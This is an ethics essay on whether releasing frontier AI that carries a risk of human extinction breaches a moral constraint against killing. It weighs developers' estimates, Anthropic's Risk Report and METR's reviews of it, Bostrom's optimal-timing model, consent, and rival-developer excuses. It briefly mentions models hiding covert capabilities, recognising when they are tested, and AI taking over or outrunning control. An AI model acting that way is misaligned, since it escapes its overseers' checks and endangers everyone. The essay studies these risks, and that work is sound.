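Developers have been unusually open about the danger. Häggström reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk at 10 to 25 per cent in 2023. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". In May 2023, both signed a public statement on the risk of extinction.

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, answered that Coxon was right and personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

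Hubinger's warning was about future systems. He called the risk from existing models "low", the Nairobi Law Monthly reported that month. Writing as evhub in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he had already called most current models "pretty well aligned" while remaining very worried about future ones. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 per cent seemed "a not unreasonable estimate".

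Anthropic's formal assessment, the *Risk Report* (2026), covers much less. Published in August, it argues that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without the company knowing. It also lists ways this could be wrong. For instance, models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, or realise more often that they are being tested. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

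METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The reassurance based on limited abilities will no longer hold as the models become more capable.

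A second review followed in November, on the danger that AI will speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Hubinger's estimate is compatible with his employer's because the two cover different things. His covers every AI that anyone might build in ten years, while the company's covers only its own models over about half a year. If a 10 per cent risk were spread evenly over the decade, the risk in each half-year would be about half of one per cent, or one in 190. The company could call that "low" in twenty reports in a row, and the risk over the decade would still be one in ten. But Hubinger expects the danger to come from later, more powerful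 systems, so the early reports should show a lower risk than this and the later ones a higher risk.

After such statements, developers can't say they had no idea an AI might kill people, though they can still say they don't know how likely it is. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control, and that it is hard to confidently put an upper limit on the risk even over a few months. But this ignorance is a poor excuse, just as fog is a poor excuse for a driver who speeds. Häggström thinks developers should have to show before deployment that the risk is small, and that so far they have failed to.

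One employee's estimate doesn't show what the whole company believes, and a director of Anthropic might sincerely think Hubinger far too pessimistic. But the director knows that the person in charge of alignment research disagrees, and shouldn't dismiss him just because his estimate is inconvenient.

### Which risks does the constraint forbid?

If the constraint forbade every act that has any chance of killing someone, nobody would be allowed to drive a car, cook for guests or build a house. Häggström notes that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe, just as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start the First World War. We could avoid forbidding all these acts by saying that they infringe people's rights in ways that are very easy to justify, but the constraint would then lose most of its strength where the risk is small.

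If the constraint instead applied only to acts that are certain to kill, it would forbid almost nothing, because almost nothing is certain. It would not even forbid an assassin from shooting someone, since the gun may jam.

A natural compromise is to apply the constraint in full above some threshold probability and, below it, to weigh the risk against the benefits in the ordinary way. We treat many activities similarly. For example, we allow ordinary driving but not driving blindfolded, although both risk killing a pedestrian. But any exact threshold looks arbitrary. If it is 1 per cent, it is hard to see why raising the risk from 0.99 to 1.01 per cent should turn a matter for cost-benefit analysis into a matter of inviolable rights.

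The remaining option is to treat an act as more wrong the more likely it is to kill. Suppose someone believes it takes a thousand lives saved to justify killing one person. On the simplest version of this view, it would take one life saved to justify a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing one person.

This view has no arbitrary line, but it can be surprisingly strict about small risks. Suppose a trip to the shops has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing a pedestrian. The trip would be justified only if it were worth as much as a one-in-ten-thousand chance of saving a life, which is a high standard for an errand like buying milk. Defenders of the view might reduce the constraint's extra weight as the risk gets smaller, or argue that pedestrians also benefit from a system of roads.

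A 10 per cent risk that an AI will kill eight billion people amounts, on average, to 800 million deaths. If justifying one killing requires saving even eleven lives, the AI would have to save 8.8 billion people, which is more than are now alive. Anyone who accepts a ratio that high could justify releasing the AI only by counting future people, or by arguing that the ratio falls when so many lives are at stake on both sides.

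### Eight thousand expected deaths

Häggström asks us to imagine a taxi driver who comes to a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks his passengers, a family, whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. An AI could do vastly more good than saving five minutes, but its developers gamble with eight billion lives instead of four, don't know the odds and haven't asked the people at risk.

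Häggström then considers much better odds. If releasing a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. This is an average over many such gambles, and in any single one, almost certainly nobody dies. Häggström calls 8,000 "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on", but he doesn't conclude that the release must be wrong. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can give strange results, and philosophers still disagree about when to trust it. If we also count the 10<sup>16</sup> future people whom Nick Bostrom thinks the Earth could support, the same risk comes to ten billion expected deaths. Häggström thinks there is no need to count them when the people already alive are in danger.

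Someone who believes in a constraint against killing also has to decide whose risk to measure. A product that is certain to kill exactly 8,000 people, chosen at random from the whole world, gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of dying, the same as the one-in-a-million AI. If the constraint protects each person separately and depends only on their chance of dying beforehand, the two releases are equally objectionable, and perhaps neither is very objectionable, because people run risks of that size all the time. If it depends on what the company will do, the releases are very different, because the company selling the product is sure to kill thousands of people, while the AI company will almost certainly kill no one.

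Knowingly killing 8,000 people clearly seems to be a serious violation, even if nobody can tell who they will be. So each person's own chance of dying can't be all that matters. But unlike the other product, the AI would leave nobody alive in the unlikely bad case. Many people would think this makes the AI worse, though not because it violates more rights on average.

The difficulty matters less at the odds that developers themselves mention. A 2 per cent risk is large enough to multiply sensibly by the number of people exposed, which gives 160 million expected deaths. It also gives each person a one-in-fifty chance of dying. Both measures therefore count heavily against the release.

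### Two skiers

Thresholds cause problems when people take several risks. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, but nobody can be sure whether he is trying to kill them or is innocent and unaware of the danger. If he is trying to kill them, shooting him is permissible. If he is innocent, an absolutist holds that killing him is wrong, whatever the benefit.

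An absolutist who accepts a threshold might say that we should shoot a skier who threatens ten people if the chance that he is innocent is below 5 per cent. Suppose two skiers on different slopes each threaten a different group of ten people, and each has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. Each skier taken alone falls below the threshold, but the chance that at least one of them is innocent is nearly 8 per cent, which is above it. The theory therefore implies that we should shoot the first skier and should shoot the second, but should not shoot both.

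One reply is that the constraint protects individuals. Each skier has a claim not to be shot unless the evidence of his guilt is strong enough, and evidence about the other skier is irrelevant to that claim. Neither skier individually bears the 8 per cent risk, so it violates neither one's claim, and we may shoot both.

On another reply, two acts can each be right though doing both is wrong. Some permissions clearly work like this. If I have one spare ticket, I may promise it to Ann or to Ben, but not to both. However, promising it to Ann leaves no ticket for Ben, whereas shooting the first skier doesn't make the second any more likely to be innocent, so it seems odd that the first shooting should make the second wrong.

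One can also apply the threshold to a whole plan rather than to each act within it. Shooting both skiers is then a single plan with a risk of nearly 8 per cent, and it is forbidden. But it is hard to say where a plan ends. A careful surgeon who operates for forty years will probably kill a patient by mistake, and if her whole career counts as one plan, it may cross any sensible threshold.

People who think the wrong grows with the probability avoid this problem, because two small risks count about twice as much as one. But they are no longer absolutists, because on their view enough benefit can justify any risk. Jackson and Smith's argument is therefore most damaging to those who want an absolute constraint that still permits ordinary risks.

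### Thirty-five releases

Developers face a choice with the same structure every time they release a new model. Häggström discusses this choice using the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's idea of a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of AI wiping out humanity that a person would accept for the sake of what AI might bring. Aaronson put his own at 2 per cent. He argued that other things may destroy us if we don't build advanced AI, and that the hope of AI saving us from them is worth that much risk. Häggström doesn't give his own figure, but says it is far below the present risk, which he thinks is well over 10 per cent.

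Aaronson's 2 per cent applies to continued AI development as a whole, and Häggström warns against applying it to each release separately. If a 2 per cent risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it would seem acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7 too, and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The chance of surviving *n* such releases is 0.98ⁿ, so the total risk of extinction is about 18 per cent after ten releases, just over 50 per cent after thirty-five, and about 87 per cent after a hundred.

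The calculation treats the risk from each release as independent. If all the models were safe or dangerous for the same reason, surviving the first would be good evidence that the others were safe too, and the total risk would rise more slowly. If either all of them would take over or none would, the total would stay at 2 per cent. But companies usually release a new model because it can do more than the old ones, so surviving a weaker model is limited evidence that a stronger one is safe.

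A company that checks each release separately against a risk threshold will never find a reason to stop. By the thirty-fifth release, the risks from the first thirty-four are in the past, and the company faces only another 2 per cent, the same as at the first. It could even get a risky model under the threshold by offering it to a tenth of its customers at a time and counting each step as a separate act.

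The reply that appeals to individuals doesn't help the company. It works for the skiers, whose risks we don't add up because each skier bears only one of them. But when a company releases thirty-five models, the same people bear all thirty-five risks. That is a reason to add the risks up, and each person can complain about a one-in-two chance of being killed.

Applying the threshold to the whole plan seems more sensible, and AI companies do have such plans, since they announce successors long before they build them. To keep the total risk for thirty-five releases at 2 per cent, each would need a risk below about 0.06 per cent, or one in 1,700. Given what Cotra reports about the state of the science, probably no one could currently show that a powerful model meets that standard.

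Even this doesn't settle how to treat several companies. If five of them each keep their whole programme within 2 per cent, the total risk is almost 10 per cent, though no company has exceeded its limit. The drift case is more extreme, because thousands of firms and governments each add a minute amount to the chance that humans lose control. If each were judged against a threshold, none would have done anything wrong. If the wrong instead grows with the probability, each has done something slightly wrong, which is more believable.

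### Does everything we do kill someone?

Developers might respond that this reasoning would also rule out everyday actions. Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The paralysis argument* that a constraint against doing harm, together with the long-run effects of ordinary behaviour, implies that we should try to do as little as possible.

Suppose I drive to the shops and hold up a few other drivers, who get home slightly later. One couple therefore conceives a child at a different moment, from a different sperm, and a different person is born. That person will hold up other drivers, and within a few generations my trip has changed who exists in much of the world. Some of the people who exist because of it will cause fatal accidents, and others will prevent them. Over the centuries, my trip will probably lead to many deaths that would not otherwise have happened and prevent about as many.

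Defenders of the constraint hold that the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason to provide an equal benefit. The expected harms of my going shopping therefore outweigh the expected benefits, which would otherwise cancel them out, and I should stay at home. The same is true of nearly everything else I could do, so I should keep as still as I can.

Someone could object that I don't do these distant harms because other people's choices intervene. That objection rules out some of the harms, but not the accidents and illnesses that nobody chose. Mogensen and MacAskill prefer to accept a very demanding duty to improve the distant future. If I have good reason to think my actions will bring enormous long-run benefits, those benefits may outweigh the harms. An AI company might welcome that answer, but it would have to show that its product has such benefits.

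Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, defends the constraint in a way that still permits everyday activities. Her defense depends on whether an act raises anyone's risk of harm, judged by what the agent could have known beforehand. When I set out for the shops, I have no reason to think that my effects on traffic make any particular person's distant future more dangerous than if I had stayed at home. The trip is as likely to save someone from an accident as to cause one. If it does lead to a death in 2150, the victim can't complain that I put them in danger, because nothing I could have known suggested that the trip would raise their risk.

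This seems right about distant effects, but it doesn't deal with every risk. I do slightly raise the risk to pedestrians when I drive to the shops, and to judge that we still need either a threshold or a wrong that grows with the probability. But this account does explain why we can care about the pedestrians without also worrying about everyone who will ever live.

It also leaves AI developers open to complaint. Nobody has specific evidence that a trip to the shops will kill more people than it saves. Developers, by contrast, can describe how a takeover might happen, have seen AI models break into real systems, and in some cases have put numbers on the danger. If those numbers are even roughly right, releasing a sufficiently powerful model raises the risk of death for everyone alive in advance, so the victims of a takeover could make the complaint that the person in 2150 can't.

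Cancelling its safety tests wouldn't help a company here, because what matters must include the evidence that it could reasonably have gathered.

The constraint also doesn't paralyze developers. I can't avoid having distant effects, and keeping still would ruin my life. But a company that declines to release one dangerous model can still sell weaker ones, study the dangerous one or go into another business.

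Developers have one way to use Unruh's reply in their own defence. If their AI would prevent enough deaths from disease and other dangers, releasing it might not raise a given person's overall risk of death. They would have to show this for each person they endanger, including the young and healthy, who would benefit less from new medicines and lose more years of life if the AI killed them.

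## Could the benefits of AI justify the risk?

A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, might cure ageing, which would help the young and healthy as well as the sick. Building it could then be a good bet for everyone it endangers. Nick Bostrom makes the most serious case for this view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The paper surprised some readers because Bostrom, a philosopher, spent much of his career warning about human extinction.

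People who want to stop AI development sometimes compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom compares it to bypass surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease. The patient may die on the operating table. If he refuses the operation, he can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing daily risk of a fatal heart attack. If it succeeds, he gains many years in better health.

Bostrom thinks we are all in the patient's position. In response to the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day, and without some breakthrough everyone now alive will die within decades.

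### Forty years against 1,400

In Bostrom's simplest model, we either launch superintelligence immediately or never launch it. Without it, people now alive have an average of 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. But the launch also has a probability *p* of killing everyone at once. It therefore raises life expectancy if

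(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *p* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate his point. If superintelligence gave people 60 more years of life instead of 40, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

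Bostrom also denies that a 97 per cent risk would be acceptable. He said in the same discussion that describing the result this way could be "highly misleading", because the model only calculates when a launch raises life expectancy. It ignores how the extra years are distributed, and it treats a person's thousandth extra year as worth as much as the first. The paper says its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

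The model also counts only people alive now. The commenter habryka objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and that if they had, humanity would probably have died out long ago. This is a good objection to using the model as a complete guide, but Bostrom says only that it might be one part of a more complex view.

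Even a little concern for future people changes the result. In Bostrom's next model, we can wait while AI becomes safer. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, people who care only about their own lifespans should wait eight months. Another commenter calculated that people willing to give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for future generations should wait about eleven years. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, considered humanity as a whole and was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational to accept. He thought selfish actors should accept even more risk.

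In the simplest model, losing control is harmful only if it kills people. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong aims might leave some or all of us alive, so the tolerable probability of building one could be higher than 97 per cent, perhaps 100 per cent. Anyone who thinks disempowerment would be a serious loss in itself needs a different model.

### How long to wait

When waiting is possible, it makes sense to wait as long as another year's fall in the risk is worth more than another year's deaths. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula then implies that we should launch when the remaining risk reaches

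(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, so that *r* is about 0.105. With death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, the best time to launch is in 9.4 years, when the risk is still about 19 per cent.

Other assumptions lengthen or shorten the wait. If people discount future benefits by 3 per cent a year, the best wait is 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait falls to 6.7 years. If each extra year of life is also worth a little less than the one before, it rises to 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is about 21 per cent.

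Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a finished system to study. He suggests moving quickly until such a system exists and then being ready to pause, usually for months or a few years, before releasing it widely.

But the fixed death rate overstates how many lives would be lost by waiting a short time. A rate of 1/40 means that 2.5 per cent of people die each year. The actual figure is less than 0.8 per cent, since 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year out of eight billion people. So a pause of a year or two would result in only about a third as many deaths as the model implies.

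### Deaths done and deaths allowed

In all these models, a death from a heart attack and a death from an AI takeover count as the same kind of loss. But if a company doesn't build superintelligence and a man dies of old age, the company has at most allowed him to die. If it builds superintelligence and the AI kills him, the company has arguably killed him, depending on how much the AI's own decision changes the company's responsibility. This difference may hold even if everyone eventually dies in both cases.

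One commenter illustrated this with a different gamble. A footnote in the paper lets *p* stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. In the model, a 97 per cent risk of killing everyone is therefore equivalent to a plan certain to kill a random 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. The plan is plainly monstrous. Bostrom replied that we might have reasons to treat "going out and killing" people differently from "allowing technological progress to continue", even if the results were equally good.

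That appeals to the distinction between doing and allowing harm. It may help a voter or a government that merely lets AI companies carry on, but it doesn't help the companies themselves, because they train and release the AI rather than just allowing progress to continue.

We can put the distinction into the model by counting years lost through killing *k* times as much as other years. Let *G* be the years each person gains if the launch succeeds, and *L* the years each person loses if it fails. In Bostrom's simplest model, *G* is 1,400 − 40 = 1,360 and *L* is 40. The gamble passes only if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *kpL*, or in other words if

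*p*/(1 − *p*) < *G*/(*kL*).

When *k* is 1, this gives Bostrom's 97 per cent again. The table shows the highest risk that passes for larger weights. It also shows the results if people gain only 20 years, and if we count lives instead of years. Counting lives means that, before we apply the weight, saving someone from an ordinary death counts as much as losing someone.

| Weight on killing (*k*) | People gain 1,360 years | People gain 20 years | Counting lives, not years |
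|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 33% | 50% |
| 10 | 77% | 5% | 9% |
| 100 | 25% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

If the AI would give us 1,360 more years, the 10 to 25 per cent risk that Amodei estimates just passes when killing has a weight of 100 and clearly fails at 1,000. If the AI would give us only 20 more years, the same risk fails even at a weight of 10. Whether we count years or lives matters just as much. Counting years makes one successful life extension worth 34 ordinary lives, which is why such large risks can pass even when killing counts heavily.

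The weight also affects how long we should wait. In the example where the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, counting killing 1,000 times as much raises the best wait from 9.4 years to about 41 and lowers the risk at launch to 0.6 per cent. Anyone who gives killing that much weight has to accept a wait during which, at the model's death rate, almost two-thirds of the people alive at the start would die.

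### Can killing have a price?

Many defenders of a constraint against killing would reject every value of *k*, because whatever the weight, a large enough benefit would still justify killing someone. If others may kill a person whenever they stand to gain a thousand times what he loses, he lacks the say over his own body that Quinn wanted to protect.

Absolutists think no benefit, however large, can justify breaking the constraint against killing. More moderate defenders think the constraint gives way in an emergency, such as when killing one person is the only way to save a million. They could use a weight as a rough guide, but they could deny that most of the extra years in Bostrom's model matter in the same way as years gained by rescuing people. Saving a child from a fire and helping a healthy man live to 1,400 both add years of life, but only the first is clearly a rescue.

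A weight also gives the wrong answer about the woman who poisoned the teapot and can save her five victims only by driving over a stranger. She will have killed someone whatever she does, so the weight multiplies the deaths on both sides, and killing one person still comes out better than killing five. But it seems that she must not drive over the stranger, because he has a claim against her that doesn't depend on how many other people she has endangered.

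Someone who agrees with Bostrom could answer that these cases all involve sacrificing some people for others. When Bob pushes the boulder, he gains and Victor loses. In Bostrom's model, the people who might die are the same people who might live to 1,400, and on average the gamble is good for them. This important difference makes surgery a better comparison than the boulder, although good odds alone don't make it permissible for a surgeon to operate.

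### Nobody has asked the patient

A surgeon who cuts open an unwilling patient wrongs him even if the operation is likely to save his life. Surgery doesn't usually seem to conflict with the constraint against killing, because the patient has accepted the risk. The comparison with surgery therefore assumes consent, which AI developers don't have from the people they put at risk.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that a single patient can veto some treatments even if many expert physicians want to proceed. Plato argued that a sick man must go to the physician, and that people who want to be governed must go to someone able to govern. Most people now reject both his politics and his medical ethics. A company that launched superintelligence because it calculated that the risk was worth taking would, like Plato, be putting expertise above the consent of the people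 affected, in this case everyone on Earth.

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, raised a similar objection in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said the analysis leaves out the patient's preferences and has a utilitarian planner decide when to operate. People want things that the model leaves out, such as a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that we can work out the consequences of a choice without deciding who ought to make it, just as someone might calculate the odds to help a patient choose. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it means the paper can't establish whether a company may go ahead.

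In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom says "not a word about consent", and doubts that Bostrom's model reflects what people want. If you asked an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, he thinks they would be more likely to dismiss the question as absurd than to answer 20 per cent, or even 1 per cent. Häggström calls it paternalism to reply that people are confused about their own interests. Similarly, a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if she thinks the refusal is foolish.

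It is harder to say what consent would involve here. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, describes scale as one of the most prominent differences between medicine and technology, since medicine typically involves one patient at a time. In his earlier paper, Häggström reports a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If every affected person has a veto, no large project can go ahead. If they don't, Hansson thinks we shouldn't call the arrangement informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

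Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a complete ban, which even he thinks may go too far. He suggests the consent of a solid majority of the world's population as a reasonable minimum. To get it, we would need well-informed voters and elections in which the risk from AI was a central issue, and in August 2025 he thought we had neither.

A majority vote would be much better than a decision by a few executives, but it wouldn't do everything a patient's consent does, because the majority would be giving up other people's protection as well as their own. We let majorities set speed limits, which affect how many people die, because the risk to each person is small and nearly everyone uses the roads. It is much less clear that 60 per cent of humanity may accept a one-in-ten chance of death on behalf of the other 40 per cent. If releasing the AI would violate a constraint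 against killing, the people who voted no could still complain that nobody else had the right to waive their protection.

### The people who can't wait

A woman with terminal cancer might reply that she didn't consent to delay either. If superintelligence could cure her and the world decides to wait ten years, she will die because of other people's choice. Requiring everyone's consent to launch would in effect let healthy people veto her best hope of survival. Bostrom thinks that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and often can't wait for a safer one.

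This is a serious complaint, and a defender of the constraint shouldn't dismiss it by saying that she is only being allowed to die, because allowing a death can be wrong. The complaint is stronger against a government than against a company. A company that holds back its own AI only fails to help her, but a government that forbids the company to release it is interfering, much as if it had stopped a surgeon on his way to a willing patient.

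But her right to risk her own life doesn't include a right to risk everyone else's. Suppose doctors could treat her only with a live virus that had a one-in-ten chance of escaping and killing most people. She could consent to the danger to herself but not on her neighbours' behalf, and a government that stopped the treatment wouldn't wrong her. It would still owe her whatever safer treatment it could find, which gives everyone a reason to use the delay well.

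Neither the people threatened by a launch nor the people who would die waiting for its benefits have consented, but that doesn't make their claims equal. If we need people's consent to endanger them but not to withhold a dangerous benefit from them, those threatened by the launch have the stronger claim. This is the usual conclusion for anyone who accepts the distinction between doing and allowing, though a consequentialist will deny it and count the deaths on each side.

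### Necessity and safer alternatives

Even if enough people agreed to a risk, double effect would rule it out if there were a less harmful way to get the same benefit. The main benefit in Bostrom's simplest model is longer life, so it matters whether we need superintelligence to get it.

In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics (preserving people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them) would be a good reason to wait longer before building superintelligence. He also thought that less advanced AI might speed up longevity research. But he noted that this research has been slow so far, and that hardly anyone has chosen cryonics.

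An example in his paper shows how much this could matter. Suppose we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years. If we then waited fifty years to launch superintelligence, people would face no more risk of dying during the wait than they now face in less than ten years. Most of us could still expect to be alive for a much safer launch.

Critics in the discussion complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models the pace of safety research in detail. Omitting that estimate is more serious for a developer than for a philosopher exploring a model. A patient offered an operation with a 20 per cent death rate would expect the surgeon to have checked whether a drug might work instead. A company that justifies risking everyone's life by citing a cure for ageing should likewise be able to explain why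 a narrower AI couldn't find one.

Delay is also a safer alternative, and Bostrom's figures often favour it. Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and safety research halves it every year. In the version of his model where extra years of life are worth progressively less, the best time to launch is in 2.3 years, when the risk is about 4 per cent. A company that launched immediately would impose nearly five times as much risk to get the benefits a little over two years sooner, and it couldn't cite Bostrom to justify doing so.

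Bostrom warns that pauses can go wrong. For example, a ban might drive research underground or into military programmes, or become permanent. Most of these dangers come from pauses that governments impose. He thinks a leading company that uses its lead to take extra precautions is less likely to cause them, and he calls this kind of pause relatively attractive. The possible harms of a badly designed law therefore don't excuse a company from testing its own model for longer.

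### Who gains and who loses

Launching superintelligence could benefit people on average and still may be a bad bet for some of those who bear the risk. Suppose it would add 20 years to everyone's life if it didn't kill them. An 80-year-old with nine years left would gain life expectancy if the risk of death was below 20/29, or 69 per cent. A child with 70 years left would gain only if it was below 20/90, or 22 per cent. At a risk of 40 per cent, the launch would raise the 80-year-old's remaining life expectancy from nine years to about 17, but cut the child's from 70 to 54.

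Bostrom thinks that giving priority to people who are worse off generally favours an earlier launch, because the old and sick have less life ahead of them. He also considers an opposing view he calls the "full cup", which holds that dying before about seventy is bad, but living far beyond seventy is not much better than reaching it. That view would favour the young and a later launch.

He rejects it, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that a child should have to risk losing seventy years of life so that old people can live longer.

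The benefits might also go to only a few people. One commenter imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would live for 1,400 years. Average remaining life would then rise by about four and a half hours, and the highest acceptable risk in Bostrom's simplest model would fall from 97 per cent to about one in 78,000. So a company that relies on the model has to show both that the AI could invent the treatment and that most people would get it.

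Bostrom mentions that people who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory, but he leaves this outside the scope of his paper. Developers have to consider it when they judge whether the benefits justify the risk. They would share the danger with everyone else but could expect far more of the rewards, so a risk that seems proportionate to them may not be proportionate for people who would gain only the medical benefits.

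## Does it matter that someone else would have built it?

A company might concede that the benefits of its AI don't justify the risk, at least to people who would share the danger but few of the rewards. It could still say that refusing to build the AI would protect nobody, because somebody else would build it, perhaps less carefully.

Anthropic has explained this defence. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei writes that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast". He expects authoritarian countries to carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped, and he can't see how anyone would persuade them not to. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have, Askell and Carlsmith call the company's strategy a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, they would rather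 have developers who care about safety at the front than leave that position to others. They admit that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably proceed with more caution and less commercial pressure, but say that Anthropic still takes "full responsibility" for its actions.

The defence claims that the company makes no difference to whether people die, since a rival's AI would kill them if the company's didn't, and also that the company lowers the risk. The defence can't rely on both claims, because a developer who lowers the risk does make a difference.

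### Franz and Sassan

Frances Howard-Snyder devised two cases that bear on the claim that building an AI makes no difference if someone else would have built it. In the first, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an SS officer called Franz tortures a prisoner to death. Torture is standard practice in the Gestapo, and if Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his friend Hans would have done the same thing in the same way at the same time. The prisoner would have fared no better, yet Franz has clearly tortured him to death. Howard-Snyder thinks that Hans's availability as a substitute "in no way diminishes Franz's wrongdoing".

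In the other case, an assassin called Sassan is about to shoot Victor. A second assassin, Baxter, is watching and will shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Sassan realises he could shoot Baxter instead, but he quickly dismisses the thought and kills Victor.

Bennett's theory seems to imply that Sassan merely allows the death, because Victor would still have died if Sassan had done almost anything else. Bennett replied that we should ask why Victor died at that moment, since he would have lived a little longer if Sassan had taken most of his other options. The encyclopedia's answer is that we can suppose Baxter would have fired at exactly the same time.

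A real rival company would act less promptly than Baxter. If its equally deadly AI would have arrived three months later, the company that released first has taken three months of life from everyone alive, or two billion years in total for eight billion people. Someone might also have used those months to find the flaw or negotiate a halt, so the rival's release was less certain than Baxter's shot.

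Unlike Franz and Sassan, developers hope that nobody will die, but "someone else would have done it" is no better an excuse for people who only take risks. Suppose a ferry captain takes passengers out in a dangerous storm, knowing that if he refuses, another captain will take them. If his ferry sinks, the fact that the other boat would have sunk too is a poor excuse.

Franz can't save the prisoner by refusing, because someone else would carry out the torture, so he has one fewer reason to refuse. But on any view that includes a constraint against doing harm, it is reason enough to refuse that he himself would be torturing a person who has a claim against it.

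The excuse also becomes circular when everyone uses it. Hans and Franz can each point to the other, and if both are right, the prisoner dies and neither man is at fault. Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, describes the same pattern in the AI industry. American companies argue that China mustn't get there first, and each believes it must beat the others because only it will use the technology morally. Together the companies do make a difference, and each is part of the reason the others hurry, so a company that says AI is coming regardless is partly predicting the effects of its own conduct.

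### George the chemist

The claim to lower the risk is more serious. Bernard Williams discussed a small-scale version of it in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). George, a chemist with young children and poor health, can't find work. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but the colleague points out that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples, who will push the research faster.

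A utilitarian would tell George to take the job. Williams disagreed. He thought each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that George shouldn't have to abandon his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans make that useful. Some readers think George cares too much about avoiding personal involvement, since the weapons will exist either way and he could slow them down by taking the job.

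George would do good by working slowly, but a careful AI company can't help that way because it has to keep up with its rivals to stay at the front. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on Anthropic's IPO prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company as planning for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and as warning that it will lose to rivals without it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says the same process could outrun our ability to control AI and that companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

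A constraint against killing also differs from a goal of minimising killings. If a gangster will murder two people unless I murder a third, there would be fewer murders if I agreed, but most people who accept the constraint think I must refuse. So a company can't show that it respects the constraint merely by showing that fewer people will probably die if it builds the AI than if a rival does.

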